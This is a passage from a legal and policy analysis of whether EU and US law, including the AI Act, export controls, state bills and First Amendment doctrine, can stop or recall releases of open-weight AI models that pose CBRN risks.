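Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks "acceptable". Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, and the measures listed include not putting the model on the market. CBRN weapons are one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and signatories must consider how they plan to release the model, so refusals that work in a hosted service may not be enough for open weights.

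This is the closest European rules come to a ban on dangerous releases, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code is also voluntary, since companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Mistral was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

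#### What "recall" can mean

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Under *Article 93*, it may request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may first hold talks in which the developer can offer binding commitments instead. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this article.

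The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for the models inside them. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines withdrawal as a measure aimed at stopping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as one aimed at getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer of a closed model can do all of this by switching the model off. A developer of an open-weight model can only delete its own download page, ask other sites to do the same, and tell known business customers to stop using the model.

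Both definitions cover any measure "aiming" at the result, so a developer could probably comply by making a serious effort, even if thousands of copies remained in use. A recall of published weights would therefore amount to a takedown, which is still worth ordering because it hinders companies and casual users.

#### Acting in time

The Commission can prevent a release only by acting before the weights are published, but the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the Commission may block a model that nobody outside the company has used. Its authority is clearer when a developer first offers the model as a hosted service in the EU, because the model is then already on the market. The hosted periods before the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 weights came out were short. A regulator that already had test results could act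 in that time, but one that still had to start testing probably could not.

According to European Commission guidance, the rules apply to developers anywhere in the world who supply a model in the EU, even free of charge. But the supply must be part of a commercial activity, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, so a hobbyist or an anonymous group might not be covered.

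People who alter a published model usually fall outside these duties too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they take on a model developer's duties only in exceptional cases, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Exempting the many small companies that adapt models to their own needs is reasonable, but the same exemption leaves a person who makes a dangerous version with fewer duties than the developer of the safer original.

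### The United States

#### Advice to monitor

In a July 2024 report to the president, NTIA advised the federal government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended that officials collect evidence about the risks, compare that evidence with agreed warning signs, and keep the ability to impose restrictions later. NTIA also considered stronger measures, including staged release and a licence for publishing weights. It recorded the argument that restricting models trained on biological data could make biological weapons harder to design and obtain. The report gave nobody the power to stop a release.

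#### Export controls

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It exempted all published weights, because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this to trying to "restrict access to the factory while the blueprints are posted online". The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

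Even without that rule, American export law generally exempts software that is already public. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog traces this exemption to the free-speech value of open access to information. But the government can narrow it. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has controlled certain gun-making files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool, even when someone posts them online. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for the weights of models with demonstrated CBRN uplift. Developers would then need a licence before posting the weights on a public website, since people abroad could download them.

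The Commerce Department has already used export law to restrict hosted models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, abroad or in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. A Lawfare article says officials had cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. The shutdown lasted 18 days before the government reversed its order.

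The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether the order was lawful, because neither the statute nor the regulations establish that using a model on an American server counts as exporting it. This objection would be weaker for open weights, because a foreign user who downloads a model receives the software itself. A similar letter sent to an American developer before publication might therefore stop a release within a day. The developer could challenge it in court, but would probably have to keep the weights private while the case was pending.

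Export rules also cover some information a model might output, such as technical data about weapons. Just Security argues that these rules fit AI badly because officials designed them for individual transfers between known parties, while a model can produce new answers for anonymous users without limit.

#### Executive orders and promises

In June 2026 President Trump also issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting system for reviewing models as a "de facto" licence in its full title. In mid-October the government had still not published the framework behind the system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. MacCarthy noted that the administration's voluntary reviews apparently leave out open-weight models.

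The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with the president on 29 September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. One of them might hold a model back because of an audit, but the reported terms do not forbid a release. Amazon and Reflection, which both published open-weight models in the weeks before the Reuters report, are not among the six.

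A much older federal law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction if the person sharing them intends someone to use them in a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular recipient plans to. A company that releases a general-purpose model to the public would normally have neither that intent nor that knowledge.

The president would probably need Congress to go much further. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. *The Once and Future Fable 5* predicts, however, that officials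 would work around, override or ignore a ruling on AI that they found unacceptable enough.

#### State laws and federal bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from making a covered model publicly available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", including mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

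SB 53, which California adopted a year later, requires a developer to publish a report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and, for large developers, their assessment of catastrophic risks. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If it promises in the framework not to release a model above some level of danger, it could be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise, but the developer writes the framework itself. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

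New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when both houses passed the RAISE Act. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model, whether openly or hosted, if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amended version dropped the prohibition, so New York, like California, has considered a rule against dangerous releases but not kept it.

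The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has the plainest prohibition of the federal bills. It begins "No person may deploy", and the penalty is at least $1 million a day. But developers would only have to take part in federal testing, not pass it, so a developer whose model got a bad result could still publish the model.

### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars federal and state governments from "abridging the freedom of speech". If weights are not speech, a government needs only a reasonable justification for restricting them. If they are, the restriction must pass one of two harder tests, intermediate or strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny requires that the restriction serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden speech much more than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a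 law targets what someone says, requires a compelling purpose and a law narrowly tailored to it.

#### The Bernstein case

Most arguments that weights are speech go back to a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated such software as a controlled export and refused him permission to publish either the program or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that his source code, the version a programmer writes and reads, was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to express scientific ideas.

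The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech", which people often cite it to support. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that the panel expressly left aside object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government let Bernstein post his work before they ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, although other courts have adopted much of its reasoning.

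Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights resemble object code because they tell a machine what to do, and even an expert cannot find an idea by reading billions of numbers. He borrows an argument from another law professor, Orin Kerr, that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. For example, someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, and users may have a right to run a model. But most people use models through hosted services and do not need the weights.

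#### His critics

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, answers in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that weights are data rather than instructions. He argues that a language model is a compressed collection of other people's speech, which its developers selected and arranged. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that curating other people's speech is expressive. The music on a CD is protected even though people cannot read the disc's etched surface, just as they cannot read a model's weights.

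He limits the argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model would get only the protection given to scientific data. A government might therefore find it easier to restrict specialised biological models than chatbots. Other writers focus on what models produce. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information from any source and on the developer's editorial choices.

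Rozenshtein has the better argument about the numbers themselves, but it may not settle the case. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, yet upheld an order against distributing it because the order concerned what the program did. The program unlocked a disc whether or not anyone understood it. A language model often helps a would-be attacker through its explanations, so a judge could reasonably see a ban based on CBRN uplift as a restriction on conveying information, and apply strict scrutiny. The ban would be easier to defend for a model that operated laboratory equipment by itself.

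Courts may not defer much to governments. In 2026 the AI company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, a far milder requirement than a ban. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, LawAI reports. The case is now on appeal.

### Bans that could survive

#### Prior restraint and *The Progressive*

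American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are official orders that stop someone from publishing rather than punish them afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

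This suspicion is a particular problem for rules on open weights. For most kinds of speech, a government can let people publish and punish them later if they break the law. With a dangerous model, punishment comes too late, so the government needs an order that blocks publication in advance, which is the kind courts are least willing to grant. The permanence of publication helps the government show that the damage would be irreparable. Showing that the damage would be direct and immediate is much harder, because someone would still have to use the model, make a weapon and carry out an attack.

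In 1979 a judge blocked a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government had sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone works it out. The judge reasoned that ruling wrongly against the magazine would seriously harm free speech, but ruling wrongly against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". About six months after the order, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran its article.

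The case gives some support to a narrow ban, since the judge accepted that a compilation of public facts could be dangerous enough to suppress. A model that learned from public text could be that dangerous too. But no higher court reviewed the decision, and Congress has passed nothing like the Atomic Energy Act for biology. Someone else's publication also made the order pointless, and the same might happen in a dispute over weights.

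#### Designing a law for both possibilities

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that legislators build free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start, because nobody knows whether courts will treat weights as speech. If the weights turn out not to be speech, the protections will have added little beyond some delay and legal work.

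Mark and Scher describe the protections that courts have demanded in other licensing systems, such as those that once required film distributors to get a censor's approval. The law must set clear standards, decisions must be prompt and open to challenge in court, and the government must justify any refusal. They also think a licence requirement for open releases could survive strict scrutiny if a court applied it. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training and advice, without requiring proof that the groups involved planned an imminent attack on the United States.

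Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, reached a similar conclusion about SB 1047 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. They expect a court would object if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them or deliberately set standards that no developer could meet.

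The table applies these arguments to five possible rules. The answers are predictions, because no court has ruled on a ban on publishing weights.

| Rule | If weights are not speech | If weights are speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open-weight models | Probably lawful | Probably fails, since it covers harmless models |
| Ban above a certain size | Probably lawful | Doubtful, since size is a poor measure of danger |
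| Ban on demonstrated CBRN uplift | Lawful | Best chance of the five |
| Ban unless the developer rules out uplift | Probably lawful | Doubtful, since the developer has to prove its case |
| Licence at an official's discretion | Probably lawful | Probably fails, since it has no clear standard |

A ban on demonstrated uplift fits free-speech law well because it requires evidence about the particular model and leaves other models alone. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, which helps the ban survive a constitutional challenge but makes it hard to use, since large trials have rarely met that burden. The more cautious rule would stop a greater number of dangerous models but is harder to reconcile with free-speech law. Legislators could compromise by requiring every developer to submit its model for testing, then giving the government a fixed period to persuade a judge to block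 the release.

That period would be hard to set. Courts have expected film censors to decide within weeks at most, while a laboratory trial like the one with novices takes months. Legislators could argue that the permanence of the release and the scale of the potential harm justify a longer wait than courts have usually allowed.

A ban could also fail strict scrutiny if an equally dangerous model were already public, because the government would have to explain how blocking the new one protects anyone. Exempting models that add no danger would answer that objection. Judges might also ask why the government had not first tried something that restricts less speech, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders.

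### After publication

Someone who builds a frontier model from scratch can hardly stay anonymous, because training takes a data centre and a large staff. An anonymous release is more likely to be a stolen model or an altered version of a public one. Police would have to identify whoever released it before bringing charges. The files might also spread through a peer-to-peer network, where users copy them directly from one another and no company can delete every copy.

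A government can put pressure on a known foreign company only through what the company values within that government's territory. The EU requires foreign developers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in Europe, and it can fine a company like Moonshot or stop it from selling hosted access there. The company could respond by leaving the European market, which would make a fine hard to collect. The United States could bar American firms from doing business with the developer.

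Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints, and Stout also favours enforcement through the firms that provide access to models. These firms include websites that distribute weights, companies that run models for customers, and cloud providers that rent out chips. The EU already requires websites to act against illegal content once they know about it. American law shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from federal criminal law, so a federal ban with criminal penalties would give the government more power over them than a state civil law would. An order to take down weights could also face a First Amendment challenge.

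Each kind of company can see only part of how a banned model spreads and is used. A website can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A company that hosts a model knows which one it is running, but a cloud provider that only rents out chips may not know what its customers run, and checking would mean inspecting the confidential work of hospitals, banks and other businesses. Officials could require cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who rent enough chips to run the largest models, which would at least leave a record for investigators.

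A government could also make it a crime to keep a banned model. But police would rarely find a private copy unless they were already investigating its owner for something else, so the law would mostly give prosecutors an extra charge in those cases.
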